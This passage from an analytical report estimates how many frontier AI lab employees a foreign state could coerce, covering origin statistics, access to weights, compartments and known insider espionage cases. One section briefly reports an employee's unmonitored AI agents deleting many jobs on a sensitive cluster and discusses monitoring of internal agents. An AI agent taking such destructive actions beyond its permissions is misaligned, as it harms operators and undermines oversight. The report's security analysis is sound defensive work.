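The proportion among the researchers could therefore be well above 15 per cent. If half of the 483 people did research and everyone with a Chinese degree was among them, the Chinese-educated share of researchers would be 30 per cent. If only 40 per cent did research, it would be 37 per cent, slightly above the share at the conference. If nearly all of them did technical work, it would stay close to 15 per cent. The count also includes people who took only a later degree in China, whom the trackers would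 leave out, but there are probably few of them.

The evidence for Meta is a leaked, unconfirmed list of 44 people the company recruited for its superintelligence lab in 2025. According to the list, half were from China and 75 per cent were first-generation immigrants. If both figures are right, at least 11 of the 33 immigrants came from somewhere other than China. But nobody outside Meta knows who compiled the list or what they meant by "from China". It might refer to birthplace, citizenship or education, or the compiler may have guessed from names. Meta had also just hired these people for a small elite team, so the list is weak evidence about the company's thousands of other engineers.

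In an article for the Chinese technology site TMTPost, zhangxinyue (2025) wrote that five of xAI's 12 founders were "of Chinese descent". That term also covers people whose families left China generations ago. One of the five is a mathematician from Hunan who studied at Harvard. A talent tracker would count him as American if his first degree was from Harvard, although he may well have relatives in Hunan.

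No newer or more official numbers seem to have replaced these. Ifeng's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) summarises an article about the Carnegie study that Damien Ma wrote for the Washington Post in November 2026. It gives the same GPT-5 and Meta counts, more than a year after the events they describe. It adds that when OpenAI presented an image generator in a livestream in April, people on social media noticed how many of the young researchers beside Sam Altman were ethnically Chinese. Their appearance doesn't show how many came from abroad, since an ethnically Chinese researcher may have been born in California.

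### Why 38 per cent is not the share of lab employees

The press sometimes misreports MacroPolo's 38 per cent as the share of employees at American AI labs who are Chinese. *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu* (China dominates the global AI workforce), an article on the Vietnamese business site VnEconomy, similarly misreports The Economist's more recent figure of 35 per cent as the share of researchers at American AI organisations who are Chinese.

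MacroPolo found that 38 per cent of the sampled NeurIPS 2022 authors at US institutions of any kind had taken their first degree in China. The press version changes "authors" to "employees", "US institutions" to "AI labs" and "studied in China" to "Chinese". For a lab with 1,000 employees, this misreading implies 380 Chinese staff, while the GPT-5 proportion would imply about 150 people with a Chinese degree.

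Many of the authors are academics. In the rankings that 세계일보 reports, three of the ten institutions with the most authors in 2022 were companies: Google, Microsoft and Meta. By 2025, Google was the only company in the top ten. OpenAI and Anthropic were in neither list. Google also employs many researchers who have nothing to do with training its most capable models.

Of the 100 Chinese-origin conference authors in the 2019 sample who had been at US institutions, Sheehan and Zhuang found 41 at US companies in 2025. More than half of the 41 worked for Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia or Tesla, and others for leading AI start-ups. Apple and Tesla are not frontier labs, so fewer than 41 worked at frontier labs, possibly far fewer.

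NeurIPS papers also leave out many people at the labs. The Economist points out that America's best researchers increasingly work at secretive labs, which publish less, while Chinese academics often need papers for promotion. Much of a lab's staff, including the engineers who run its computing clusters, its security team and its contractors, would not publish at NeurIPS anyway. Some of these people may have more access to the model weights than a well-known scientist does.

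It is unclear which way all this biases the estimate. American universities have many doctoral students from China, so counting students probably makes the Chinese share at the conference higher than at the labs. But labs recruit from these doctoral programmes, and the leaked Meta list suggests that their research teams can have a higher share than the conference. The evidence allows only a rough estimate that about 15 to 40 per cent of research staff have a first degree from a Chinese university. The share of a lab's entire staff, including sales and administration, is probably near or below the bottom of that range.

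### Staying in America

Of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 were at companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or held postdoctoral posts. The 87 stayed through six years of visa trouble, a pandemic that cut most flights, and a series of criminal cases against Chinese-born scientists, many of which collapsed.

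*Voices of Innovation*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, supports the result for immigrants in general. It found that 87 per cent of the leading AI researchers in the United States who were born or educated abroad were still affiliated with a US institution in September 2022. The matching percentages are a coincidence, since the two studies covered different people over different periods.

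Recent graduates seem more willing to leave. The Economist found that in 2019, 12 per cent of the Chinese authors with graduate degrees from abroad had returned to China, and that by 2025 the share was 28 per cent. Both findings can be true because Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who already had positions in America in 2019, while The Economist's later figure includes people who finished their studies after that and went home to a booming AI industry.

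A high retention rate offers little reassurance about espionage, because it keeps the group of insiders a foreign state could coerce large. A researcher who goes home is no longer an insider at an American lab, and the state can employ him openly and ask him what he remembers without needing to threaten him. He may also take trade secrets with him, but that is a different problem from coercion.

Staying in America also doesn't show that an employee's relatives have left China. Chinese-born researchers who had recently moved back, or gone between the two countries, told The Economist that being near family was one reason for returning. Those who stay may on average have weaker family ties in China, or fewer elderly parents to look after, but many of them presumably weighed the job against the distance from family and chose the job, and they would still care what happened to their parents.

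Long residence in the US can weaken the Chinese state's hold on an employee. Over six years, she may become a US citizen, which ends the legal duty that China's intelligence law imposes on Chinese citizens. Her parents may also move to the US or die. But becoming a US citizen doesn't protect relatives who still live in China. A tracker doesn't record any of these changes, so its data doesn't distinguish a researcher who arrived in 2012 from one who arrived in 2024.

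Chinese police can also reach a person who lives in America when that person visits China. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), a Greek report on the Carnegie study, notes that Beijing has introduced rules that let it stop some Chinese citizens from leaving the country for months or years. The rules apply to people who break China's export controls in ways that threaten its industrial or technological security. An engineer who has only worked in California would not obviously fall under them, but one who previously worked for a Chinese AI company might. The rules could also make a hint about being kept from leaving more credible to engineers they don't cover.

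Retention also affects whether a state uses threats or offers. According to InfoCom, Ma told an interviewer that pay at Chinese AI companies has come fairly close to Silicon Valley levels. As offers improve, more of the researchers who would return for money and good jobs will have done so. Those still in America will be harder to attract, and a state that wants something from them will have fewer ways to get it without coercion. This is a version of the substitution argument, but it is limited because a country that hires more of the people it wants has less need of the others.

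### A first degree and a family

MacroPolo uses the country of a researcher's first degree to estimate where they grew up, because few people put their birthplace on LinkedIn. The estimate is reasonable, but first degrees are a worse guide to citizenship, since a graduate of Peking University may have been an American citizen for 15 years. MacroPolo wrote that 42 per cent of top researchers in 2022 were "foreign nationals" working in another country, although it had collected data on degrees and employers, not citizenship.

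As a guide to who has relatives under a state's control, the first degree errs in both directions. It includes people who are not within reach:

- A Tsinghua graduate whose parents and sister have all moved to Vancouver.
- A Korean who took her first degree in Beijing and whose family lives in Seoul.
- A graduate of a Hong Kong university who grew up in London.

Counting researchers by where they earned their first degree also misses some people a foreign state could coerce. Jagran mentions a Chinese-born doctoral student at Princeton, previously at MIT, who came to the United States as a teenager and had an asylum case when immigration officers detained her at an airport in Washington. If her first degree is from MIT, as her early arrival suggests, a tracker would code her as American. Asylum seekers often have particular reason to fear what their old government might do to their relatives.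 American-born employees with in-laws under a foreign state's control would also count as American.

CSET also found that leading researchers born or educated abroad were more likely than others to collaborate frequently with colleagues in their probable country of origin. Such contacts could give a state a way to approach a researcher, but they give it nothing to threaten. They are also ordinary in science. Top researchers in the United States, whatever their background, collaborated more with researchers in China than with those in any other foreign country.

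Origin would therefore be a poor way to identify which employees to worry about. Suppose a state had coerced one employee. An employer who suspected all 72 people with Chinese degrees on the GPT-5 list would be wrong about at least 71 of them. This is relevant to the calls to bar foreign nationals from sensitive work, which a later section discusses.

Suspicion also directly affects whether threats succeed. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, in which 42 per cent felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Several Chinese engineers told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officials had searched their own devices or those of friends and colleagues. The Economist reports that some Chinese researchers feel obliged to explain at American AI meetings that they are not corporate spies.

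People in that position may well doubt that reporting a threat would end well for them. As the worked example in the previous section showed, fewer reports make threats more worthwhile for the state. So a lab that treats its Chinese staff as suspects may make coercing them more attractive to the state.

### How many people a state could reach

The data are poor, but they allow a rough estimate for one lab and one state. The GPT-5 list includes 72 people who had a Chinese degree. If a third of them have parents, siblings or children in China, the Chinese state could threaten 24 of them through close relatives. If two-thirds do, the number is 48, and if nine-tenths do, it is 65. No survey gives the true fraction, but a third seems low because many of them are probably in their twenties or thirties with living parents.

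These numbers cover only China, and they leave out Chinese-born contributors who took all their degrees elsewhere, employees with Chinese in-laws, and OpenAI employees not credited on that list. The Chinese state could therefore probably threaten at least a few dozen OpenAI employees through close relatives, and the same is probably true of other labs of a similar size that recruit from the same universities.

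The difference between 24 and 65 matters less than it may appear. As in the first section's example, a state that approaches even ten people is very unlikely to keep every attempt secret. An intelligence service would be exposed long before it had approached everyone in either group, so a larger group mainly gives it more choice. It would want the few people who fear for their families and can also copy the weights or know an important training method. One such person may be enough, but even 24 candidates are useless to it if none has that access or knowledge.

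## What a single employee can reach

What a state gains by coercing one employee depends on whether she has access to the weights, has access to code and experimental results, or can share only what she remembers. This varies a lot by job. An engineer with access to the weight files may have to ask a scientist without it why the last three training runs went wrong.

### Weights, code and memory

Many more people can use a model than can open or copy its weights. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's latest risk assessment, roughly 50,000 people working for outside vendors exchanged messages with Anthropic's models between May 2025 and April 2026 to give feedback on them. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few such contractors had reached models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most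 capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took any weights. A state that coerced someone with this kind of access would get answers from an unreleased model, which might help with distillation, but not the model itself.

Fewer employees need the weight files, but they include more than a handful of security engineers. RAND's 2024 study of weight security distinguished five settings where a lab must protect weights: training, research, internal use, the public service, and copies installed on customers' premises. Each needs people to run it. Researchers who adjust a model or study its inner workings may need the weights as much as the engineers who maintain the servers.

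Code and experimental results are more widely spread. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list developers' hard drives, documentation and collaboration tools among the places that hold a lab's insights. A custom training system can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which is too much to memorize but makes a very small file. Failed experiments are valuable too, since a rival who knows about them can skip some expensive runs.

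In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its shared codebases contained some of its research code and the large majority of the nontrivial code it used directly in model development or infrastructure. This suggests that many engineers work on the same code, though it doesn't show how much of it each one can read. Colleagues review changes before they enter the shared code, and a Claude model checks whether each change does what its author claims. A coerced employee trying to plant a flaw there would have to get it past both.

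The third thing an employee has is what she knows. A lab can't take this away as it can quickly revoke her access to a file, and she takes it with her when she visits her family. She may remember why a method works but not the settings that made it work at scale, so the recipients would have to use some computing power to rediscover them.

### Why an insight travels more easily than a weight file

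In late 2023 Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting "that one file", meaning the model weights. A defender can at least specify where such a file should be and treat any copy elsewhere as a warning sign. The benchmark for the second of RAND's five security levels for weights already requires a lab to keep them only on servers, not on staff laptops.

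The size of the weights file also helps. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The company announced them on 22 May 2025, according to Crouse's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab lets 10 gigabytes a day out of a protected system and that the weights take up 2 terabytes. Copying them out would take 200 days, or about six and a half months, which is roughly how far Chinese models are thought to lag behind American ones. By then, the copy would be worth little. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and said it expected to tighten them until a thief would find it very hard to get the weights out before the company noticed.

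The same limit does not protect an insight. A 20-page description of a training method might take up 100 kilobytes, which could be sent in about a second under that limit. A spoken description doesn't use the lab's network.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name several properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect. A large engineering system is harder to carry off than a simple trick. An insight is harder to protect when many people need it for their work. New training methods, for example, often require broad access within research teams because researchers have to test and improve them. Protection also depends on where the insight resides and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished model's behavior. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

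One knowledgeable employee can be enough for a thief to steal an insight. One willing or frightened person is usually not enough to steal weights, because at a well-run lab a colleague must approve the access and the copying has to go unnoticed. The two kinds of theft overlap somewhat, since access to weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

### Who can reach the weights, lab by lab

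**Anthropic** has published the most detailed of the accounts discussed here. Its May 2025 announcement mentioned more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to weights. The February 2026 risk report describes ten of the most notable. A second employee must approve requests for the weights and other sensitive resources, and only devices that the company manages and has approved can log in to systems that contain weights. Staff with privileged cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour. Technical rules stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter, and a central system monitors for unusual activity. According to rud.is, the August 2026 edition lists the same ten, but the public version redacts caveats on six of them.

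The list does not include the number of people who can get access, but it suggests whom to count. Anthropic defines "sophisticated insiders" as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or who can request time-limited access. A coerced employee would very likely belong to this group, which Anthropic says its current protections are not designed to stop (a later section compares the labs' positions). Under this definition, counting only people with standing permissions would give too low a number, because it would leave out those who can request temporary access.

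People at other companies are also near the weights. In February 2026 Anthropic's main models were also available through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so those companies control some of the computers that run them. The August report gives this spread of computing power across providers as one reason why weights will become harder to protect. Another reason it gives, similar to the substitution argument, is that stealing the weights becomes more attractive as customer checks and defences against distillation close off other ways of extracting a model's abilities.

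**OpenAI** tightened its internal rules in 2025 after accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, citing a Financial Times report from that July, describes "tenting", which limits employees to projects for which they have specific clearance. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model in 2024, staff could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that tenting also separated code and data. OpenAI also kept internal systems off the internet unless someone had approved a connection, and required fingerprint scans for sensitive rooms.

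Design & Reuse, a website for chip designers, repeats one employee's description of tenting: "you either had everything or nothing". If that is accurate, tenting cut the number of people who knew about a project without limiting what each of them knew. It also slowed work. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that tenting frustrated some teams and kept even senior staff apart. These articles overlap so closely that they probably all derive from the Financial Times, so they amount to one piece of evidence, which is more than a year old.

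**Meta**'s position is harder to date. VentureBeat reported in late 2023 that Meta had committed to letting only people "whose job function requires" it access the weights of its unreleased frontier models. How strict this limit is depends on who decides what a job requires.

The practices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are a poor guide to those at Google DeepMind and xAI. Google DeepMind, for instance, belongs to a company that runs its own data centres, so employees outside the lab may be able to reach the machines that hold its weights. The calculation below therefore describes a hypothetical lab.

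Labs have legitimate reasons to keep the number of people with access private, since a foreign service could use that number too. As a compromise, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that labs report indicators of insider threat mainly to regulators, in confidence, and leave them out of public summaries.

### AI agents that act for staff

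Labs now give much of their programming to AI agents, which read files, write code and run commands for the employee who starts them. If an agent works with her permissions, it can open only the files she can open.

An AI agent lets an employee do more with the access she already has. An engineer with access to a million lines of code would need months to read them, but an agent could search them in minutes and summarise the parts that matter. Time and expertise, rather than access rights, have often limited what one person can take. If a state coerced her into answering questions about work outside her speciality, she could now give much better answers than she could have given from memory.

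Agents may also weaken the boundaries between compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools with broad access, such as coding assistants and research systems, might inadvertently show staff compartmented information they are not authorized to see. Security practitioners at frontier AI companies had identified this as a growing concern. If a tool has access to the whole codebase and anyone can query it, employees may learn more than the access list permits. The remedy is to limit the tool to the access of the person using it, although this makes it less useful to researchers who want to combine ideas from several teams.

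Unlike conversations, agents leave traces. In February 2026, Anthropic had automated monitoring on a large majority of its staff's use of Claude Code, its coding agent. The August report describes a case in which one employee's unmonitored agents deleted many jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic believes this was a mistake by the agent. By 31 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company had extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its frontier models and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

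It is unclear which systems an agent can reach in practice. In a follow-up to a letter of 10 August 2026, the office of US Representative Casar told Anthropic that it had not fully said which internal systems a compromised model could reach. Casar was worried about the model rather than a coerced employee, but the answer would help with both problems, because whoever directs an agent may be able to use it to get into any system it can reach.

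Agents probably help a coerced employee collect more code and results. They probably help much less with access to weights, because a second person's approval and the limits on outgoing data apply whether a person or an agent makes the request.

### How many people are within reach

Access and origin can be combined by multiplying the number of staff with a certain kind of access by the share of them who come from a given country, and then by the share of those who have close relatives there. China is the example because the data on it are the best.

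| Input | Value | Assumed or documented |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who can reach weights | 200 | Assumed |
| Staff who hold valuable insights | 1,500 | Assumed |
| Share from China, low | 15% | Documented for the people OpenAI credited on GPT-5, who had at least one Chinese degree; assumed for other labs |
| Share from China, high | 38% | Documented for authors at US institutions at one 2022 conference; assumed for lab staff |
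| Share of those with close relatives in China | 70% | Assumed |

For weights, this gives 200 × 0.15 × 0.7 = 21 people at the low end and 200 × 0.38 × 0.7 = 53 at the high end. For insights, it gives 158 to 399. The Chinese state could threaten these people through close relatives, though most of them would presumably never hear from it. At the invented rate from the first section, one in five would give in to a threat, which is 4 to 11 people with access to weights and 32 to 80 with valuable insights.

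The result is proportional to each input, so the input with the widest plausible range, the number of staff with access, matters most. It could easily vary by a factor of 25, depending on how a lab is organised and whether the count includes people who may request access but seldom do. The share from China varies by a factor of about 2.5. The share with relatives in China could be anywhere from a third to nine-tenths, a factor of 2.7, which would put the low estimate for weights between 10 and 27 people and the high estimate between 25 and 68.

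| Staff with access (assumed) | Within reach if 15% come from China | Within reach if 38% do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 5 |
| 200 | 21 | 53 |
| 500 | 53 | 133 |
| 1,500 | 158 | 399 |
| 3,000 | 315 | 798 |

*All rows assume that 70% of those from China have close relatives there.*

Few public facts narrow down how many employees at a lab can access its model weights. Anthropic had about 300 employees in late 2023, so at most about that many of its own staff could have had access then. It has grown a great deal since, but new salespeople and support staff don't need access to the weights. Two hundred is a reasonable guess for a large lab with need-to-know rules, but so is 50 or 500.

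The 38 per cent figure describes conference authors and probably overstates the Chinese-educated share at labs, especially among the systems engineers and security staff who can open weight files. The 15 per cent figure includes people in marketing and design, so it may understate the share among researchers. For people who can open weight files, about 20 per cent seems a sensible central guess, which would put 28 of them within reach. People with valuable insights are mostly researchers, so a higher share may fit them better. A 30 per cent share would put 315 of them within reach.

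The calculation counts everybody as equally useful. Of the 28 people, some may have access for one week a year, and others may work on a small model that no government would risk a scandal for.

### What compartments change

Restricting access does a lot to protect weights. If all 3,000 employees of the imaginary lab could open them, 315 to 798 people would be within reach. Limiting access to 200 people would reduce that number by 93 per cent, and limiting it to 20 would leave 2 to 5. Few labs could go that far while researchers still need to work on the models, but granting access for a few hours at a time, rather than permanently, has a similar effect on any given day.

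Requiring a second person's approval lowers the chance that a coerced employee can do what the state demands, without changing how many employees the state can reach. In the earlier worked example, this was enough to make threats the least attractive route. A threatened employee can also truthfully say that she can't do it alone, though an official in her home town may not believe her or care.

Limited access also makes it harder for a state to know whom to threaten. If 200 of 3,000 staff can reach the model weights, an employee chosen at random has a 1 in 15 chance of being one of them. A state choosing at random would have to approach about ten people to have an even chance of finding one, and that person might still refuse. Ten approaches would be very unlikely to stay secret. A state that knows who does which job can choose its targets better, and job titles are often public.

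The same rules do much less to protect insights. If half of the 3,000 employees know something valuable, restricting access has only halved the number of useful targets, and a state that picks an employee at random has an even chance of choosing a useful one.

Dividing the insights among teams helps a lab protect a particular secret, such as the method behind a new model. Suppose that the 1,500 people work in 15 compartments of 100 each, with no knowledge of each other's work. Only 11 to 27 of the people the state could reach would then know any one secret, fewer than have access to the weights. But a state that would accept any useful technique still has 158 to 399 people to choose from. Compartments limit the damage from each coerced employee much more than they limit the number of employees worth coercing.

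Strict compartments are also hard to maintain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a progression from informal need-to-know habits to written membership lists for each compartment, then to encryption between compartments, and finally to a rule that nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive ones. They think the last rule is particularly difficult for AI research, because researchers often need to combine insights from several fields. The people who combine them, such as research leads and executives, know the most and are the least constrained by compartments.

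People also change teams and remember what they learned on the old one. If the average employee in the imaginary lab has worked in three of the 15 compartments, about 300 people know each secret, and 32 to 80 of them are within reach. Some of what they remember will be out of date, which limits the harm, but a lab can only speed that up by inventing something better.

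## What known insider cases show

By the estimates above, the Chinese state alone could threaten dozens of people with access to weights at a large lab, and hundreds who know something valuable. But as of early December 2026, no public case shows a government coercing a frontier lab employee. The closest cases concern four men who worked at Google, Twitter and OpenAI. Prosecutors have alleged that a foreign state offered the men money or work, or that they had ambitions in one, but have not alleged threats. This excludes general claims, such as former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's claim that there are spies in the labs.

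### Google and Twitter

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, used his access to copy confidential material about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account. A grand jury indicted him in 2024 on four counts of theft of trade secrets. By then he had been secretly working for two technology companies in China, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*. He had also applied to a Chinese talent programme. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage as well as theft of trade secrets. Under US law, economic espionage requires that the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. The verdict therefore ties the theft to the Chinese state's interests, but the jury did not need to find that an official had asked him for the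 files.

Two Twitter employees gave Saudi officials information the officials wanted in order to identify their critics. Twitter was not an AI lab and the officials were not seeking technology, but the case is relevant because the employees helped a government that could threaten relatives at home. One of them was Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen who managed media partnerships for the Middle East. In 2022 a jury found him guilty on six counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent. The Justice Department said he took bribes for users' private information, according to Straight Arrow News' *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*.

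According to Courthouse News' *Judge May Free Ex-Twitter Worker in Saudi Spying Case*, the former Twitter employee had looked up only two users, one of them a prominent critic with more than a million followers, and prosecutors said the Saudi government paid him $300,000 and gave him a luxury watch for it. When FBI agents came to his house to ask about a $100,000 payment, he allegedly went downstairs and printed a fake consulting contract to explain it (The Seattle Times, *Federal prosecutors block the pretrial release of Seattle man accused of spying*).

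Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, allegedly accessed far more accounts, over 6,000 according to Johnson and Hay in *Ex-Twitter employee accused of spying for Saudi Arabia granted bond*. Of these, 33 were the subject of Saudi law enforcement requests, which suggests that somebody was telling him whom to look for. Twitter discovered the access and put him on leave in late 2015. He left for Saudi Arabia with his family within days of learning about the investigation, and a prosecutor told a court there was evidence that the Saudi government had helped him.

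Of the four men, Alzabarah is the most likely to have faced a threat that never became public. Saudi police could reach his relatives, and no court has examined why he helped. But prosecutors alleged that he did it for pay. He also took his wife and child to live in Saudi Arabia, which seems unlikely if he was afraid of its government, though he was also escaping arrest.

Another prosecution could easily be miscounted as state-linked. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* reports that a grand jury indicted three engineers, Samaneh Ghandali, Mohammadjavad Khosravi and Soroor Ghandali, over the alleged theft of secrets from Google and other firms. Prosecutors say that confidential data went to places including Iran. But people also send files to their home country to start a business or impress an employer, so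 without an allegation that the Iranian government was involved, the case shouldn't be counted as state-linked.

### The OpenAI recording case

Abdulrahman Alfozan is the only person in this group who worked at a company that mainly builds frontier AI. He has pleaded not guilty, and the conduct described below is what prosecutors allege. He is a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025 on a salary of $385,000 with a $2.2 million equity grant, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. He had lived in the United States for 15 years, had held a green card since 2020 and was applying for citizenship.

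Prosecutors say that on 28 September 2026 he hid an audio recorder in a USB port behind a television in a conference room that OpenAI's executives used. He had allegedly altered the recorder so that it exchanged no data with the television, and had encrypted its memory card. They say he used his wife's AI chatbot account in the preceding days to research how to build such a device. Executives met government officials in the same room around that time.

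OpenAI staff found a recorder hidden in the company's offices on 30 September. On 5 October, its security staff found a bag containing a second recorder and an employee's wallet and ID, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). OpenAI said it had seen no sign that the employee had improperly opened or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him.

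The Saudi engineer held in the OpenAI case faces a single charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors wrote in an October filing that he may have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both (quoted in The Straits Times, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*). They have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets.

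The alleged Saudi connection rests mainly on WhatsApp messages. Prosecutors say Alfozan was in frequent contact throughout 2025 and 2026 with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to come home and join an AI initiative. "Saudi needs you more than [sic] the US!" the royal wrote. Alfozan agreed, but said he would not leave until his stock had vested. Investigators also found that he had opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs" and used an internal OpenAI tool to look up the company's meetings with a Saudi ministry and with HUMAIN, the state's AI company, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

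Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, with his wife and their three-month-old son. After his arrest, his wife and son flew out on 10 October on business-class tickets that a Saudi military official had bought. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles then offered to pay whatever bail the court set and promised not to issue him travel documents. The magistrate judge, Alex Tse, called the offer of money a "blank check", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. On 19 October, Tse ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk.

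The defence disputes almost all of the inferences drawn from these facts. Alfozan's lawyers offered his naturalisation interview on 6 November as evidence that he meant to stay in America. He was also due to start two months of parental leave in October. In a filing on 20 November, his lawyer wrote that he "has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and had given investigators access to his phone. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the defence also wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent.

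Prosecutors replied on 23 November that they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of OpenAI meetings from throughout September, many with discussions of "what may be trade secrets". He had sorted them by date, kept AI-generated transcripts of some, and apparently uploaded at least some recordings to Dropbox. They also found a photograph of a confidential term sheet on his phone, as The Straits Times reported in *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026).

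Both sides' statements could be true. US law requires proof that a trade-secret thief intended to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner (the thief included), so a recording that contains trade secrets does not by itself prove theft. Prosecutors had said a week earlier that they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government. On 24 November Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

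In December, KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that the government had asked a judge to return the former OpenAI engineer to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia. *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (Constantin, 2026) reports that District Judge Vince Chhabria has set the trial for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

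If prosecutors are right about the recordings, the case supports the earlier argument that insights are easier to take than weights. Limits on outgoing data don't stop someone from carrying out a memory card in a bag, and an engineer got access to conversations that the company's compartments should have kept from him. OpenAI found the device in the conference room within two days of its placement on September 28. But the recordings date from throughout September, so most of them must have come from another recorder that nobody had noticed.

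### An offer is not a threat

| Person | Employer | What he could reach | What a state offered, or he sought | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | Google | Confidential files on AI computing systems | Work with Chinese companies; a place in a talent programme | Convicted in January 2026 |
| Ahmad Abouammo | Twitter | Users' private data | Money and a watch | Convicted in 2022 |
| Ali Alzabarah | Twitter | Users' private data | Payment (alleged) | Left for Saudi Arabia; not tried |
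| Abdulrahman Alfozan | OpenAI | Meetings in an executive room (alleged) | A job in Saudi Arabia (alleged) | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |

The messages that prosecutors have described in the Alfozan case don't support the claim that states are already coercing lab staff. The royal was offering work, and if Alfozan had declined he would have kept his job, his stock and his application for citizenship, so the offer wasn't coercion as the first section defined it.

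The messages don't establish that he was recruited as a spy either. Many governments openly urge emigrants to come home, and Saudi Arabia wants engineers for the AI industry it is building. Cybernews noted in *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* (2026) that the court filing doesn't specify whether the royal told him to record anything or to steal from OpenAI. Some of his Saudi contacts also have a more ordinary explanation, since CNBC found that he was a venture partner in a Saudi investment firm.

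His reported answer about the stock fits the earlier argument about pay. A $2.2 million equity grant gave him a reason to delay a move that otherwise appealed to him, but it would have protected him much less against a threat to his parents.

The flights are harder to interpret. A military official might buy tickets for a stranded mother and baby out of kindness or consular duty, to help a useful agent, or to get them to a place where the state controls what happens to them. Once they had landed in Riyadh, the Saudi government could threaten them, and Alfozan, in California, would have had to take such a threat seriously. But thousands of other employees also have families within reach of a government that could threaten them. Nobody has alleged that an official threatened Alfozan's family, and his alleged recordings came before they left.

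A state can also combine offers with threats, and job offers and payments are much more likely than threats to leave a written record. The four cases therefore show that states, or people connected to them, make attractive offers to technology workers, but they are weaker evidence about whether those workers were also threatened.

### Coercion in other espionage records

The nearest thing to a base rate for coercion comes from Taylor and Snow's 139 Americans charged with spying, four of whom (2.9 per cent) had been blackmailed. If blackmailed spies are discovered only a quarter as often as others, those four cases represent 16, and the true share is 16 out of 151, or about 11 per cent. The people in that dataset also differ from AI lab staff, because few of them had close relatives under Soviet control. If one in ten did, or about 14 people, and all four blackmail cases were among them, the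 share in that group would be 29 per cent. In its survey of Chinese economic espionage, which covers people more like AI lab staff, ITIF attributes insider thefts to patriotism or profit, but that survey too can include only discovered cases. A reasonable starting guess for the coerced share at AI labs is between a few per cent and a quarter, though there is little evidence for the top of that range.

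In other technical fields, some states have threatened people through relatives or during visits home. William Sebold, a German-born American who had worked in US aircraft plants, went to see his mother in Germany in 1939. German agents pressed him to spy in the United States, and he agreed because he feared reprisals against his family. He then told an American consulate, and the FBI used him as a double agent to catch a ring of 33 spies. More recently, Iran arrested Ahmadreza Djalali, an Iranian disaster medicine specialist who worked in Sweden, during a visit in 2016, and a court sentenced him to death for spying for Israel. He has said that he had refused to spy in Europe for Iranian intelligence, a claim that is hard to check from outside Iran. Both cases became public because the men did not comply. If Sebold had complied and been caught, a jury would probably have convicted him like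 any other German spy.

### What the absence of cases proves

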